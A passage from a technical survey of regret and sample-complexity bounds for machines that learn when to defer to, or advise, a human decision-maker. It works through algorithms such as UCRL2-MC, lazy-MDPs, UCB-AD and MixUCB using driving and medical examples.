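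**Optimism bounds the regret by the model error.** If the truth is in the sets, the optimistic value U is at least as large as the true optimal value, because the true model was one of the candidates. For episode k this gives

V^{π*} − V^{π_k} ≤ U − V^{π_k}

The regret is at most U − V^{π_k}, which does not involve the unknown optimum. Both terms are values of the same policy π_k, U in the optimistic model and V^{π_k} in the real world, so the difference between them comes only from the model's error.

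**The error splits into a human part and an environment part.** Follow π_k through both models one step at a time. If the optimistic driver differs from the real one by an L1 distance w, then what remains of the episode can be misjudged by at most Hw. The same holds for the road. Adding up the steps gives

U − V^{π_k} ≤ H · E[ Σ_t w_agent(s_t, d_t) + Σ_t w_env(s_t, a_t) ]

where w_agent and w_env are the widths of the confidence sets, with any width above 1 counted as 1. The expectation is over the states that the car really visits. A wide set in a state the car never reaches does no harm, and a wide set in a state it often reaches soon shrinks.

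**The widths add up slowly.** The widths for a given state and agent fall as one over the square root of the number of visits. Over n visits they add up to a multiple of

1 + 1/√2 + 1/√3 + … + 1/√n ≤ 2√n

There are |S||D| pairs of a state and an agent, and together they receive T visits. The sum of the square roots is largest when every pair receives the same number, which gives 2√(|S||D|T). Multiplying by H and by the √|A| in the width gives the human part. For the environment there are |S||A| pairs, and the width contains √|S|. Because the algorithm updates its counts only between episodes, the constants are a little larger. Up to constants and logarithms, the result is

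R(T) ≤ H√(|A||S||D|T) + H|S|√(|A|T)

with probability at least 1 − δ. In the full statement the constants are 13 and 12, and each square root also contains a logarithm of T.

The regret bound grows as √T, so the regret is sublinear. The bound is the same for every human policy μ, whether the driver is an expert or chooses at random, although a better driver raises the benchmark.

The bound is also very loose. The driving simulation that Balazadeh and colleagues ran has about 1,900 states, three actions and ten steps per episode. Each step has a cost of at most 1, so the regret can never exceed the number of steps, T. For a simulation of this size, the environment term alone is larger than T until the car has driven about a billion steps, even ignoring the constant and the logarithm. The simulation lasted 200,000 steps, and its regret was growing more slowly than T well before the end. The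 theorem therefore establishes the long-run rate but gives no useful bound for a run of that length.

### One team and many teams

An obvious objection to UCRL2-MC is that UCRL2 can learn to switch without any layers if its action is the choice of who acts. Its bound is then H|S|√(|D|T). When there are fewer agents than states, the environment term in UCRL2-MC's bound is the larger one, so the bound is roughly H|S|√(|A|T). With two agents and four actions, UCRL2-MC therefore has a worse guarantee than UCRL2.

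Plain UCRL2 has the tighter bound here because it has less to learn. It only has to estimate where the car ends up when the driver is in charge and when the software is. UCRL2-MC has to estimate where every action leads and which actions the driver and the software take. Balazadeh and colleagues acknowledge that UCRL2-MC's bound is weaker and report that the two algorithms had similar regret in their simulations with one team. They also expect that a closer analysis could replace |A| with the number of actions the agents use, since the algorithm does not need to learn about actions that nobody takes.

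Their main reply is that knowledge about the road can be reused. Consider a manufacturer with N cars, each with its own driver, on roads with the same transition probabilities. UCRL2-MC can keep a separate confidence set for each driver and one shared set for the roads. If T is the number of steps per team, the total regret over all teams is then at most, again up to constants and logarithms,

N · H√(|A||S||D|T) + H|S|√(|A|NT)

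The human term grows linearly with N because what one car learns about its driver does not apply to other drivers. The environment term grows only as √N because the teams share NT observations of the same roads. Plain UCRL2 cannot share observations between teams because its estimates mix the road with a particular driver, so its bound is N times the bound for one team.

The table shows the bound per team for 800 states, four actions and two agents, in multiples of H√T.

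| Teams | Human term | Environment term | UCRL2-MC total | UCRL2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 1,600 | 1,680 | 1,131 |
| 4 | 80 | 800 | 880 | 1,131 |
| 16 | 80 | 400 | 480 | 1,131 |
| 100 | 80 | 160 | 240 | 1,131 |
| 400 | 80 | 80 | 160 | 1,131 |

The two terms are equal when N = |S|/|D|, which is 400 teams here. With more teams, most of the bound comes from learning how each driver behaves, and adding more cars hardly helps.

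Learning several tasks in a shared environment takes even fewer episodes when the tasks differ only in their reward functions. According to *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the number of episodes needed to learn good policies for M reward functions in one environment grows only as a power of log M. Adding a driver requires more episodes than adding a reward function because each driver's policy is also unknown.

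### What it costs to learn about the human

The software learns about the road no matter who is driving, but about the driver only when the driver is in control. Each handover made to learn about the driver incurs the penalty c, and the driver may also do worse than the software would have.

In a simple example, a car meets the same junction once per episode. The right action earns 1 and the wrong one earns 0. The software picks the right action half the time, and the agent knows this. The driver picks it with an unknown probability q. With a deferral penalty of c = 0.1, deferring is worth q − 0.1 and acting is worth 0.5, so the agent should defer if q is above 0.6. If q is really 0.4, each deferral loses 0.2, with 0.1 from the penalty and 0.1 because the driver is right less often than the software.

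An agent that tries to save money by trusting its averages can do much worse. Suppose q is 0.8 and the agent calls the driver once. With probability 0.2 the driver gets it wrong, and the driver's average is now 0. An agent that goes by the average never calls again, so it never corrects this estimate and loses 0.2 in every remaining episode. Its expected regret is about 0.04K, which is linear in K.

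*To Defer or Not to Defer?* describes the same problem with the roles reversed. In its setting, the human expert is always right, and the system has to learn how often a language model is right at each level of confidence. The system sees the correct answer only if it defers, so once it starts accepting the model's answers at some level, it gets no more evidence about that level. To avoid this, the system plans with a pessimistic estimate of the model's accuracy, which amounts to optimism about deferral, and so keeps deferring until it has enough evidence to stop. In the paper's experiments, a version that used plain averages instead had this problem.

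A car that keeps control learns nothing about its driver, but some kinds of caution do not prevent learning. In *Asymptotically and Minimax Optimal Regret Bounds for Multi-Armed Bandits with Abstention*, Yang, Jin and Tan (2024) study an agent that can turn down an option's uncertain reward and still see what it would have been. One of their examples is a company that pays an advertising platform per sale instead of per click, and still learns how well the platform converts.

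### Why the worst case grows as √K

Even a better algorithm cannot avoid most of this regret at the junction if the driver is close to the break-even point. If a good driver has q = 0.6 + Δ and a bad one has q = 0.6 − Δ, the agent loses Δ each time it acts when the driver is good or defers when the driver is bad.

The agent can only tell the drivers apart by watching them, and each deferral gives one observation. The standard measure of how much an observation helps is the relative entropy between the two distributions. Here it is at most about 19Δ² if Δ is no more than 0.1. Relative entropy adds up over observations, so even K deferrals give no more than 19KΔ². By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any event can then differ between the two drivers by at most

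√(19KΔ²/2) ≈ 3.1 · Δ√K

Now let Δ = 0.16/√K, so that this difference is below 1/2. For K = 10,000 the drivers would be right 60.16% and 59.84% of the time. Take the event that the agent defers in more than half of the episodes. Its probability is nearly the same for both drivers, or at least within 1/2, so

P(mostly defers | bad driver) + P(mostly acts | good driver) ≥ 1/2

The agent loses at least ΔK/2 if it makes either mistake. Its expected regrets with the two drivers therefore add up to at least ΔK/4 = 0.04√K, so its expected regret with at least one of them is at least 0.02√K. This bound holds for any algorithm, since we assumed nothing about the one the agent uses.

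The constant is small, but the rate matches the upper bound. The rate must also depend on the number of states. If the car meets |S| different junctions equally often, and the driver's skill at one reveals nothing about the others, the agent faces |S| separate learning problems of K/|S| episodes each. The losses add up to a multiple of |S| · √(K/|S|) = √(|S|K).

### Why a fixed gap gives a logarithm

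The argument relied on choosing drivers that get closer to the break-even point as K grows. A real driver has some fixed q. Suppose it is below 0.6 by a fixed gap Δ. After n deferrals, an optimistic agent's upper estimate of q is the average so far plus √(2 ln K / n), and the agent stops deferring when this falls below 0.6. That takes roughly 2 ln K / Δ² deferrals, each of which loses Δ, so the regret is about

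2 ln K / Δ

With Δ = 0.2 and K = 10,000 episodes, the agent defers about 460 times and loses 92. Over a million episodes, it defers about 690 times and loses 138, which is only 50% more loss for a hundred times as many episodes.

The regret of any algorithm that works for every driver must grow at least logarithmically in K. If the agent stops deferring after n disappointing deferrals, it may be abandoning a good driver who was unlucky. The probability of this mistake shrinks exponentially with n, but the resulting loss is proportional to K, so n must grow at least as fast as log K to keep the expected loss small.

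The two rates are consistent because the regret also cannot exceed ΔK, the regret from being wrong in every episode. When K = 10,000, a gap of 0.2 leads to a regret of about 92 and a gap of 0.001 to at most 10. Regret is largest, about 430, at a gap of 0.043, which is hard to detect but still large enough to matter.

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* proves upper and lower bounds on regret for a problem in which deferred cases also wait in a queue. With M levels of confidence and T cases, its algorithm's regret is at most of order M log T when every level's accuracy stays a fixed distance from the point where deferring becomes worthwhile. In the worst case, the regret is at most of order √(MT), up to logarithmic factors. The lower bounds match these rates. Only the levels at which the system should accept the model's answer contribute to the logarithmic lower bound. At those levels, the system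 has to defer to learn that deferring is a mistake. At the other levels, deferring is the right choice, so learning from it adds no regret.

An algorithm can have both a good worst-case guarantee and a good guarantee for a fixed problem. Yang and colleagues have an algorithm that achieves the best possible rate by both standards in their abstention model. A separate literature gives bounds that grow as log K for general MDPs, but UCRL2-MC has only the √T bound.

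### Tighter bounds since 2022

Later work has improved the regret bounds for episodic reinforcement learning in general, and these bounds apply to deferral if the choice of who acts is treated as the action.

Much of the looseness in the regret bounds of UCRL2 and UCRL2-MC comes from the confidence sets for the environment. A set that covers a whole distribution over |S| next states needs a width of about √(|S|/n), but planning uses only the average value of the next state, which the agent can estimate to within about H/√n. UCBVI, a 2017 algorithm, therefore adds a bonus of roughly this size to the reward of each action instead of searching through a set of distributions. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives the best possible worst-case rate for S states and A actions as √(HSAT), ignoring logarithms. If the transition probabilities may change from step to step,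 each state counts as H different states, and the rate becomes √(H³SAK), or H√(SAT).

UCBVI reaches this rate only after at least S³AH³ episodes, which is about a trillion with 800 states, two agents and ten steps per episode. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) removed this requirement in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning*. Their algorithm matches the lower bound for any number of episodes K, up to logarithmic factors.

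For a single team with free switching, their result gives a rate of H√(|S||D|T), which is 40 per team in the units of the table. The agent would also have to estimate the average reward from deferring, which normally adds a smaller term. UCRL2-MC's human term alone is 80, so on this comparison the general algorithm has the better bound for any number of teams, even though it shares nothing between them. The advantage that Balazadeh and colleagues proved for many teams is over UCRL2 and does not extend to the newer methods.

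However, the logarithms change the comparison. The newer bound, by Zhang and colleagues, has the fifth power of a logarithm under the square root, while the bound for UCRL2-MC has the first power. If the logarithm is 20, which is realistic for a problem of this size, the fifth power multiplies the bound by about 1,800 and the first power by about 4.5. The newer bound is then worse for any practical number of episodes.

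Zamir, Boone and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Log Gap*, trace these logarithmic factors to optimism. To keep their value estimates optimistic in every episode, earlier algorithms multiply each bonus by a factor that grows with log K, which adds regret even in states they have visited thousands of times. Zamir and colleagues let this factor shrink as visits accumulate. Their value estimates are therefore sometimes too low, and most of the proof shows that these errors add little regret. The expected regret is then of order √(H³SAK), with no logarithmic factor, but only once K is sufficiently large. The analysis also assumes that the agent knows the rewards.

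Zhang and colleagues also show that the regret bound is smaller when the best policy has a low expected cost. If that cost is C per episode and the maximum is H, the main term is multiplied by √(C/H). A driver and a car that together could almost always avoid accidents would have a low C. With H = 10 and C = 0.1, the main term is a tenth of its worst-case size. The bound also includes a term of order SAH², which does not grow with K.

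None of these newer algorithms estimates the human's policy separately from the environment, so a manufacturer using one would have to start learning from scratch with each driver. Combining their bonuses with the road estimates that UCRL2-MC shares across drivers looks feasible, but it would need its own proof because the human's unknown policy would add a second source of error to the value estimates.

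## Results when the penalty falls on interrupting the human

UCRL2-MC has to hand over control to learn how good the driver is. Often, though, the driver has control by default, and the machine must decide when to step in. It incurs the intervention penalty β each time it acts or gives advice. In episodes of fixed length, the planning problem is the same as the earlier one with c = −β. The learning problem is different because the machine can observe how the driver drives without incurring the penalty, but it can only learn how the driver responds to advice by giving some.

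### Lazy-MDPs

The simplest model of this kind is the lazy-MDP of Jacq and colleagues, in which any default policy can stand in for the human. At each step the agent either takes an ordinary action, which incurs a penalty of β, or takes a "lazy" action, which has no penalty and lets the default policy choose. The agent's value is the reward it collects minus β for each step on which it takes control, with both discounted by a factor of γ per step. If the task goes on forever, an agent that always takes control incurs a total discounted penalty of β/(1 − γ).

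The best agent takes control only where the lazy-gap, computed net of penalties, exceeds β. The upper threshold for β, from which the agent never takes control, is again the largest advantage over the default policy. Jacq and colleagues also derive a lower threshold, below which the agent is never lazy:

β_min = min_s [ max_a Q*(s, a) − Σ_a μ(a | s) Q*(s, a) ] / [ 1 + Z*(s) − Z^μ(s) ]

Here Q* is the best value without penalties. Z*(s) is the expected discounted number of steps left, including the present one, when the best policy makes every choice. Z^μ(s) is the same quantity when the default policy makes the current choice and the best policy makes all later ones. The numerator is the reward lost by being lazy once, and the denominator is the number of penalties avoided, which is 1 if the length of the episode is fixed. If the default policy tends to prolong the episode, being lazy now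 means more penalties later, so the denominator is smaller and the threshold rises.

If the default policy is optimal in even one state, the lower threshold is zero. Jacq and colleagues illustrate this with a grid where the agent must cross three rivers on slippery bridges. Reaching the goal earns 1 and falling into the water loses 100. The default policy is optimal on land and random on the bridges. For any positive penalty below the upper threshold, the best agent takes control only on the bridges.

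With a random default policy, the penalty can also help an agent explore. In another grid, an agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a treasure, while an apple worth 0.1 lies close to the start. An agent trained with Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, learned to take the apple instead of the treasure. With a penalty of β = 0.03, the agent kept moving randomly, because random moves carried no penalty, and eventually learned to reach the treasure. With β = 0.05, it never took control. On the Atari game Frostbite, some lazy agents scored twice as much as a standard agent, although each result is an average of only three runs.

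### Advice that the driver may ignore

A lazy agent that takes control always gets the action it wants. A machine that can only give advice has less influence. Chen and colleagues describe this influence by the adherence level θ(s, a), the probability that the human takes action a in state s after the machine has advised it. If the machine advises a, the human acts as follows:

- with probability θ(s, a), the human takes a;
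- with probability (1 − θ(s, a)) · μ(b | s) / (1 − μ(a | s)), the human takes some other action b.

If the machine defers, the human follows μ. Suppose a driver who gets no advice at a junction brakes 60% of the time, steers left 30% and accelerates 10%. If the machine advises steering left and θ is 0.8, the driver steers left 80% of the time. The driver splits the other 20% between braking and accelerating in the usual ratio of six to one, braking about 17% of the time and accelerating about 3%.

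The machine can treat each piece of advice as an action in an MDP of its own. Let P(b | s, a) be the probability from this rule that the human takes b after advice a. Then

r^M(s, a) = Σ_b P(b | s, a) r(s, b)

p^M(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b P(b | s, a) p(s′ | s, b)

and the machine pays β whenever a is not "defer". These are the same averages as for deferral, with the human's response to advice in place of μ. If θ is always 1, the machine is in effect a lazy agent.

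*The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, by Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, uses a slightly different rule. The human follows the advice with probability θ and otherwise acts according to μ, which may also pick the advised action. The overall probability of that action is therefore θ + (1 − θ) μ(a | s), and using this as the adherence level in Chen and colleagues' rule gives exactly the same behaviour. Chen and colleagues' rule is more general because it also allows advice to make an action less likely. Under their rule with θ = 0.2 at the junction, for example, the driver would steer left less often when advised to do so than when given no advice.

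### Why the best decision can be bad advice

A human may follow only part of a plan, so the plan that would be best if followed in full is not always the best one for the machine to recommend. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show this with a five-state example, restated here with a car.

A driver can reach a destination worth 1 by a main road or by a valley road, where the view is worth an extra 0.1. At the end of either road, one turn leads to the destination and the other to a dead end worth 0. Without intervention, the driver takes the main road and turns correctly, for a total of 1. The driver has never used the valley road and would always take the wrong turn at the end of it. The best plan is to take the valley road and turn correctly, for a total of 1.1.

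Now suppose that the driver follows each piece of advice with probability θ, independently of the others. If the machine recommends the best plan, the result is worth

θ(0.1 + θ) + (1 − θ) = 1 − 0.9θ + θ²

This exceeds 1 only if θ is above 0.9. At θ = 0.8 it is 0.92, so the advice makes the driver worse off. A driver who accepts the first suggestion and ignores the second ends up at a turn they would never have reached alone. For any θ below 0.9, the machine should recommend the main road.

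In the published example, the recommended policy also gives wrong directions at the end of the main road. This does no harm if the driver follows every suggestion, because the car never gets there, but at θ = 0.8 the wrong directions lower the value from 0.92 to 0.76. A planner that works backwards through every state, including those its policy would not reach, avoids this mistake but not the first.

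Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that for every θ strictly between 0 and 1, the loss from ignoring adherence can be arbitrarily large. In the driving example, if the destination is worth W instead of 1, recommending the valley road loses θ(W(1 − θ) − 0.1) compared with saying nothing. With W = 1,000, even a driver who follows 99% of advice loses about 9.8 on average for a view worth 0.1.

Finding the best advice is no harder than ordinary planning if θ, the probability that the human accepts the advice, and μ, the policy the human follows otherwise, are known. The planner replaces the reward of each action a by θ r(s, a) + (1 − θ) Σ_b μ(b | s) r(s, b), does the same with the transition probabilities, and solves the resulting MDP. When θ is the same for every action, the best advice for a single decision is always the best action, because the outcome of a refusal doesn't depend on what was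 suggested. The best advice can differ from the best action only over several decisions, or when people follow some kinds of advice more readily than others. Suppose a bold manoeuvre is worth 1 but the driver accepts it only 30% of the time, a gentler one is worth 0.8 and the driver accepts it 90% of the time, and the driver's own choice is worth 0.2. Advising the bold manoeuvre is worth 0.44, and advising the gentler one is worth 0.74.

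A driver may not decide by coin flip whether to follow advice, so Grand-Clément and Pauphilet also consider a human who chooses when to comply in the most harmful way possible, but always complies with probability at least θ. The best advice is the same as for the coin-flipping human. A designer who knows only a lower bound on adherence can therefore plan with that bound and get the best guaranteed value. The result does not extend to a human who will change behaviour in at most k states and picks those states in the most harmful way. In that case, even calculating the value of a given recommendation is computationally intractable.

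Partial adherence can also help if the recommended plan is not optimal. In a second version of the example, a destination worth 2 replaces the dead end. Neither the driver's plan nor the machine's reaches it when followed throughout, but a driver who follows half of the machine's suggestions often does. This driver gets 1.55 on average, compared with 1 for the driver's plan and 1.1 for the machine's. Mixing the plans cannot do better than both of them if either one is optimal.

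### What the penalty guarantees

A machine that takes adherence into account may still find a small benefit from advice at almost every step, and a driver may not want to hear all of it. The penalty β filters out advice with little benefit. Chen and colleagues prove that wherever the best policy under the penalty gives advice, following up that advice with the best possible policy is worth at least β more than leaving the human alone to the end of the episode:

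Q*_t(s, a) − V^μ_t(s) ≥ β

Both values on the left are before penalties.

The proof takes three steps. Let V*_β be the optimal value net of penalties, and suppose that the best policy gives advice a in state s at step t. One alternative is to stay silent from now on, which incurs no penalties and is worth V^μ_t(s). Since advising is optimal, it must be worth at least as much:

r^M(s, a) − β + Σ_{s′} p^M(s′ | s, a) V*_{β,t+1}(s′) ≥ V^μ_t(s)

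Penalties cannot raise the optimal value, so V*_β is at most V*, the optimal value without penalties. Replacing V*_β with V* therefore cannot decrease the left-hand side, which becomes Q*_t(s, a) − β. Adding β to both sides gives the result.

The same argument gives a slightly stronger bound. Let n be the expected number of times the policy gives advice from this step to the end, including now. Its expected total penalty is βn, so its expected reward before penalties must exceed V^μ by at least βn. Q* is at least as large as that reward, so the gain is at least βn.

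The weather example shows why the converse fails. In that example, the software should never act when β exceeds 0.24. Yet at β = 0.3, acting first and then continuing as well as possible gains 0.34 before penalties, which is more than β. To gain that much, the software would have to act 1.5 times per journey on average, so its penalties would average 0.45, which is more than the gain.

Chen and colleagues suggest solving the problem for several values of β to find where advice matters most. States in which the machine still advises at a high β are critical, and a driver can choose the level of interruption that suits them.

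### Learning how readily the driver follows advice

The results so far assume that θ is given. Chen and colleagues first consider a machine that is given the road, the rewards and the driver's own policy, but not how the driver responds to advice. Their algorithm, UCB-AD (short for "upper confidence bound" and "adherence"), relies on the fact that a more compliant driver never lowers the optimal value.

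They prove this by having the machine imitate a less compliant driver. Suppose the driver would steer left 30% of the time without advice, 60% of the time with advice if less compliant, and 90% of the time with advice if more compliant. With the more compliant driver, the machine can advise steering left half the time and stay silent the other half. The driver then steers left with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6, just like the less compliant driver, and the other actions keep their usual proportions. In general, the machine gives the advice with probability

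(θ_low − μ(a | s)) / (θ_high − μ(a | s))

The advisor can therefore achieve any value with the more compliant driver that it can achieve with the less compliant one. This remains true after subtracting penalties, because imitating the less compliant driver requires less advice.

The proof assumes that advice never makes the advised action less likely, and the result can fail without this assumption. For example, a driver might toss a coin to choose between a good action worth 1 and a bad one worth 0. The driver still tosses the coin when advised to take the good action, but always takes the good action when advised to take the bad one. The machine can therefore get 1 by advising the bad action. If the driver becomes more compliant and tosses a coin after that advice too, the value falls to 0.5.

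When the assumption holds, optimism about θ is enough for optimism about the whole problem. UCB-AD starts by assuming that the driver follows all advice. In each episode it plans with its current upper estimates of θ, gives the resulting advice, and counts how often the driver takes it. The upper estimate for each piece of advice is the observed frequency plus a margin that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of times the machine has given it.

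On the valley road with θ = 0.8, UCB-AD therefore begins with the wrong recommendation and loses 0.08 per journey. Each time the car reaches the end of the valley road, the machine observes whether the driver takes the advised turn. Once its upper estimate for that turn falls below 0.9, it recommends the main road instead. With 10,000 journeys and a failure probability of δ = 0.05, this takes a little over a thousand visits to the turn. A machine that began with a low estimate would recommend the main road from the start and never learn whether the driver was reliable enough for the valley.

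Let S be the number of states and A the number of actions. Chen and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the number of episodes in which UCB-AD's policy falls short of the optimal value by more than ε is at most of order

H²S²A/ε²

up to logarithms. A general-purpose algorithm of the same type has a bound of H³S²A/ε². UCB-AD saves a factor of H because θ is the same at every step of an episode, so all the steps contribute to one estimate. The road and the driver's own habits may change from step to step, but the machine knows those already. The probability of each next state depends on θ in a straight line, so an error in θ leads to an error of at most the same size in that probability.

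Chen and colleagues also call a second general-purpose bound, H⁴SA/ε², suboptimal for this problem, but it is smaller than theirs when S exceeds H². With 800 states, four actions, ten steps and ε = 1, their bound is about 260 million episodes and the general-purpose bound is 32 million, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. However, their proof supports a smaller bound than their theorem states, because one of the two factors of S can be replaced by the largest number of states that can follow a single step. If a car can reach only five states from any given state, their bound falls to 1.6 million. In their simulations with a simplified version of the game Flappy Bird, UCB-AD had lower regret than a general-purpose algorithm.

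### Learning for every penalty at once

The second algorithm, RFE-β, starts with no information about the road, the rewards, the driver's policy or θ. RFE stands for "reward-free exploration", which means the machine first gathers data where its estimates are most uncertain, without trying to earn rewards, and only then selects what to optimise.

To measure its uncertainty, the machine calculates a number W for each state, step and piece of advice. W is large if the machine has seldom given that advice there, or if the advice tends to lead to states that it knows little about:

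W_t(s, a) = min{ H, 16H² φ/n_t(s, a) + (1 + 1/H) Σ_{s′} p̂^M_t(s′ | s, a) max_{a′} W_{t+1}(s′, a′) }

where n_t(s, a) counts how often the machine has given advice a in state s at step t, p̂^M is the estimated transition probability, and φ grows with the number of states and the logarithm of the number of observations. In every exploratory episode the machine follows the advice with the largest W, and it stops when W at the start of the episode is small enough.

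The machine can then use this data to plan for any β. Changing β changes the penalty for advice, which the machine knows exactly, but does not affect how the driver or the road behaves. One period of exploration therefore gives a policy within ε of the best for every β from 0 to H simultaneously, with probability at least 1 − δ.

Chen and colleagues summarise the number of exploratory episodes as H⁵SA/ε². The full theorem multiplies this by 6 ln(4HSA/(εδ)) + S, a constant, and more logarithms. In the example with 800 states, 6 ln(4HSA/(εδ)) + S is about 890, mostly from S, and multiplying by it gives around 280 billion episodes. The constant in the proof exceeds three million. As with UCRL2-MC, the bound does not indicate how long a real machine would need.

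Two of the five factors of H come from the range of penalties. A penalty can be as large as H, so the machine has to estimate values H times more accurately, and this takes H² times as many episodes.

A cap of D pieces of advice per episode on average can be handled through the penalty β, so the same exploratory data are enough for every cap between 0 and H. The resulting policy is worth at most 2ε less than the best policy that respects the cap, and it exceeds the cap by at most ε on average. Chen and colleagues compare this with an earlier algorithm that needs about H²S³A/ε² episodes for one cap fixed in advance, or about 200 billion in the example. RFE-β needs a similar number for a single cap, but its data can be reused if the driver changes the cap.

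### Counting bad episodes and adding up regret

These guarantees bound the number of episodes, whereas the earlier ones bound the total loss. For UCB-AD, the bound is on episodes in which the policy is more than ε below the optimum. For RFE-β, it is on episodes the machine needs before it can produce a good policy. Both are "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantees.

A limit on the number of bad episodes does not guarantee sublinear regret, or vice versa. Suppose one learner loses 1 in each of the first 100 episodes and 0.05 in every later one. With ε = 0.1, only the first 100 episodes are bad, but regret grows linearly. A second learner loses 1 in episodes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and nothing in the others. Its regret after K episodes is about √K, which is sublinear, but its number of bad episodes grows without limit.

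RFE-β resembles the first learner. It may lose up to H in each exploratory episode, even before penalties, and up to ε in each episode after that. If it explores for M/ε² episodes, its regret over K episodes is at most about

HM/ε² + εK

A smaller ε reduces the later losses but lengthens the exploration. The best compromise is to make ε proportional to K^(−1/3), and the bound then grows as K^(2/3), faster than √K. During exploration, the driver must also put up with advice that the machine gives only to collect data.

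UCB-AD does better because it does not need ε as an input. Its guarantee holds for large and small ε in the same run, with only a slightly larger logarithm. Let M = H²S²A. At most 4M episodes have losses between 1/2 and 1, at most 16M have losses between 1/4 and 1/2, and so on. Each group can contain four times as many episodes as the one before, with half the loss per episode, until the groups include all K episodes. The total regret is of order √(MK) = HS√(AK), plus a term for the few episodes with losses above 1, which does not grow with K.

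### When the driver's own habits are unknown too

UCB-AD requires knowledge of what the driver does without advice, and RFE-β avoids this requirement only by exploring for a very long time. *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Dieckow and Murena, 2026) takes a third approach, in which the machine starts with a family of plausible users and infers during use which one it is assisting.

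They begin with an example similar to the valley road. At the first step, going left earns 0.5 and ends the task. Going right leads to a second choice, where right earns 1 and left loses 1. An inexperienced user goes left at the first step and would choose at random at the second. If the user accepts each suggestion with probability θ, suggesting right at both steps has an expected value of (1 − θ)/2 + θ². This exceeds the 0.5 that the user gets alone only when θ is above 1/2.

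Their "belief assistant" assigns a probability to each combination of acceptance level and user policy. Before every suggestion it draws several combinations at random according to these probabilities, finds the best advice for each, and picks one of the answers. It then watches what the user does and updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule. If the machine suggests action a, a user with acceptance level θ and policy μ takes action b with probability

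θ · 1{b = a} + (1 − θ) μ(b | s)

where 1{b = a} is 1 if the user takes the suggested action and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the user is equally likely to be a compliant type, who accepts 80% of suggestions, or a resistant type, who accepts 20%. Both types pick one of four actions at random when they don't accept a suggestion. If the user takes the suggested action, the probability that they are compliant rises to 0.85/(0.85 + 0.4) = 0.68. If the user takes a different action, it falls to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.2) = 0.2. Taking a different action is stronger evidence because a user who ignores the suggestion will still sometimes take the suggested action by chance.

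Dieckow and Murena tested the assistant in a small grid world with simulated users who are drawn to some landmarks and avoid others. When acceptance was 0.3 or lower, it clearly outperformed an assistant that always suggested the best action for the task, and matched one that knew the user's parameters. When the user acted at random, a behavior outside the family it considered, it did about as well as the assistant that always suggested the best action.

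In a separate test, performance fell most when the machine greatly overestimated acceptance. UCB-AD overestimates acceptance by design but corrects the estimate as refusals occur. A machine that will not keep learning cannot make this correction, so a low estimate is safer, in line with Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's result on lower bounds. Dieckow and Murena prove no regret bound for their assistant and leave open how much regret a machine incurs by always suggesting the best action for the task.

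In all of these models except the belief assistant's last test, giving advice does not make the user less likely to follow later advice. In that test, the user's willingness to accept suggestions decayed exponentially, and the assistant could choose to say nothing. It learned to save its suggestions for the critical states.

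## Regret bounds for single decisions and for humans with limited time

Advice at one junction changes where the driver is at the next. When decisions don't affect later cases, as with the melanoma images, the agent has no transition probabilities to learn. This is a contextual bandit problem, in which the agent sees a case in each round, chooses an action and receives the reward for that action alone. Its learning is still limited by how much it can infer from one outcome and how much of the human's time it can use.

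### Why a fixed human makes learning easier

*A Bandit Model for Human-Machine Decision Making with Private Information and Opacity* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2022) studies a program and a human who decide together. In one example, a program examines pictures of the eye for signs of diabetic damage and sends the doctor a message, which could be a score, a suggested treatment or a highlighted image. The doctor, who may also know the patient's family history, picks one of K actions, and both then see a reward between 0 and 1. The program has N₁ policies for turning a picture into a message, and the doctor has N₂ policies for turning a message into an action. The paper measures regret against the pair of policies that works best together.

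This is hard because the doctor has private information and neither side can see how the other decides, so the program cannot tell what the doctor would have done after a different message. Without these obstacles, the two could learn with a regret of at most √(2TK ln(N₁N₂)) over T rounds. With either obstacle, the worst-case regret is at least a constant times √(TN₁), even if there are only two actions and the doctor always follows the same policy. For instance, if the program can highlight an image in 1,000 styles, it may learn nothing from trying one style about how the doctor would respond to the other 999.

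Learning to defer avoids this problem because the program has only K + 1 possible messages: the K actions, which it carries out itself, and "defer". If it defers and the patient does well, that outcome counts in favour of every policy that would have deferred on the same picture. For a fixed human, Bordt and von Luxburg obtain a regret of at most

√(8T(K + 1) ln N₁)

Here K is the number of actions, not the number of episodes. The extra 1 stands for "defer", and N₁ is the number of policies the program chooses among. With 10,000 patients, four actions and 1,000 policies, the bound is about 1,660, or 0.17 per patient. Increasing the number of policies to a million raises the bound to about 2,350, whereas √(TN₁) grows 32-fold. A fixed penalty c for deferring changes only the reward for that option.

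The doctor's private information does no harm here, because the program learns the value of deferring directly from the outcomes.

If the doctor is also learning, the program's best policy may depend on what the doctor has learned so far. To prove their bound, Bordt and von Luxburg rule this out by assuming that the difference in expected reward between any two of the program's policies is the same whichever policy the doctor follows. This holds if the doctor has a single fixed policy. It also holds if a fixed rule assigns each case to the doctor or the program, but then the two cannot learn that rule while they are learning everything else.

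When the condition fails, the doctor can choose which of the program's policies to run and learn from the results. This gives a regret of at most √(2TKN₁ ln(N₁N₂)), close to the lower bound. Bordt and von Luxburg compare this approach to the common practice of training a few candidate programs and testing which one works best with doctors. The approach is feasible only if N₁ is small.

### Asking only when uncertain

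The bound for learning to defer does not limit how often the program calls the doctor. *MixUCB* (Su, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) bounds both the regret and the number of calls. Its algorithm keeps a range of plausible rewards for each action and, following the principle of optimism, considers the action whose range has the highest upper end. It takes that action if the range is narrower than a threshold Δ, and otherwise hands the case to a human expert.

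If the ranges contain the true rewards, the algorithm never loses more than Δ by acting on its own. The best action's reward is at most the upper end of its range, which is no higher than the upper end of the chosen action's range. The chosen action's reward is at least the lower end of its range. The two rewards therefore differ by at most the width of the chosen action's range, which is below Δ.

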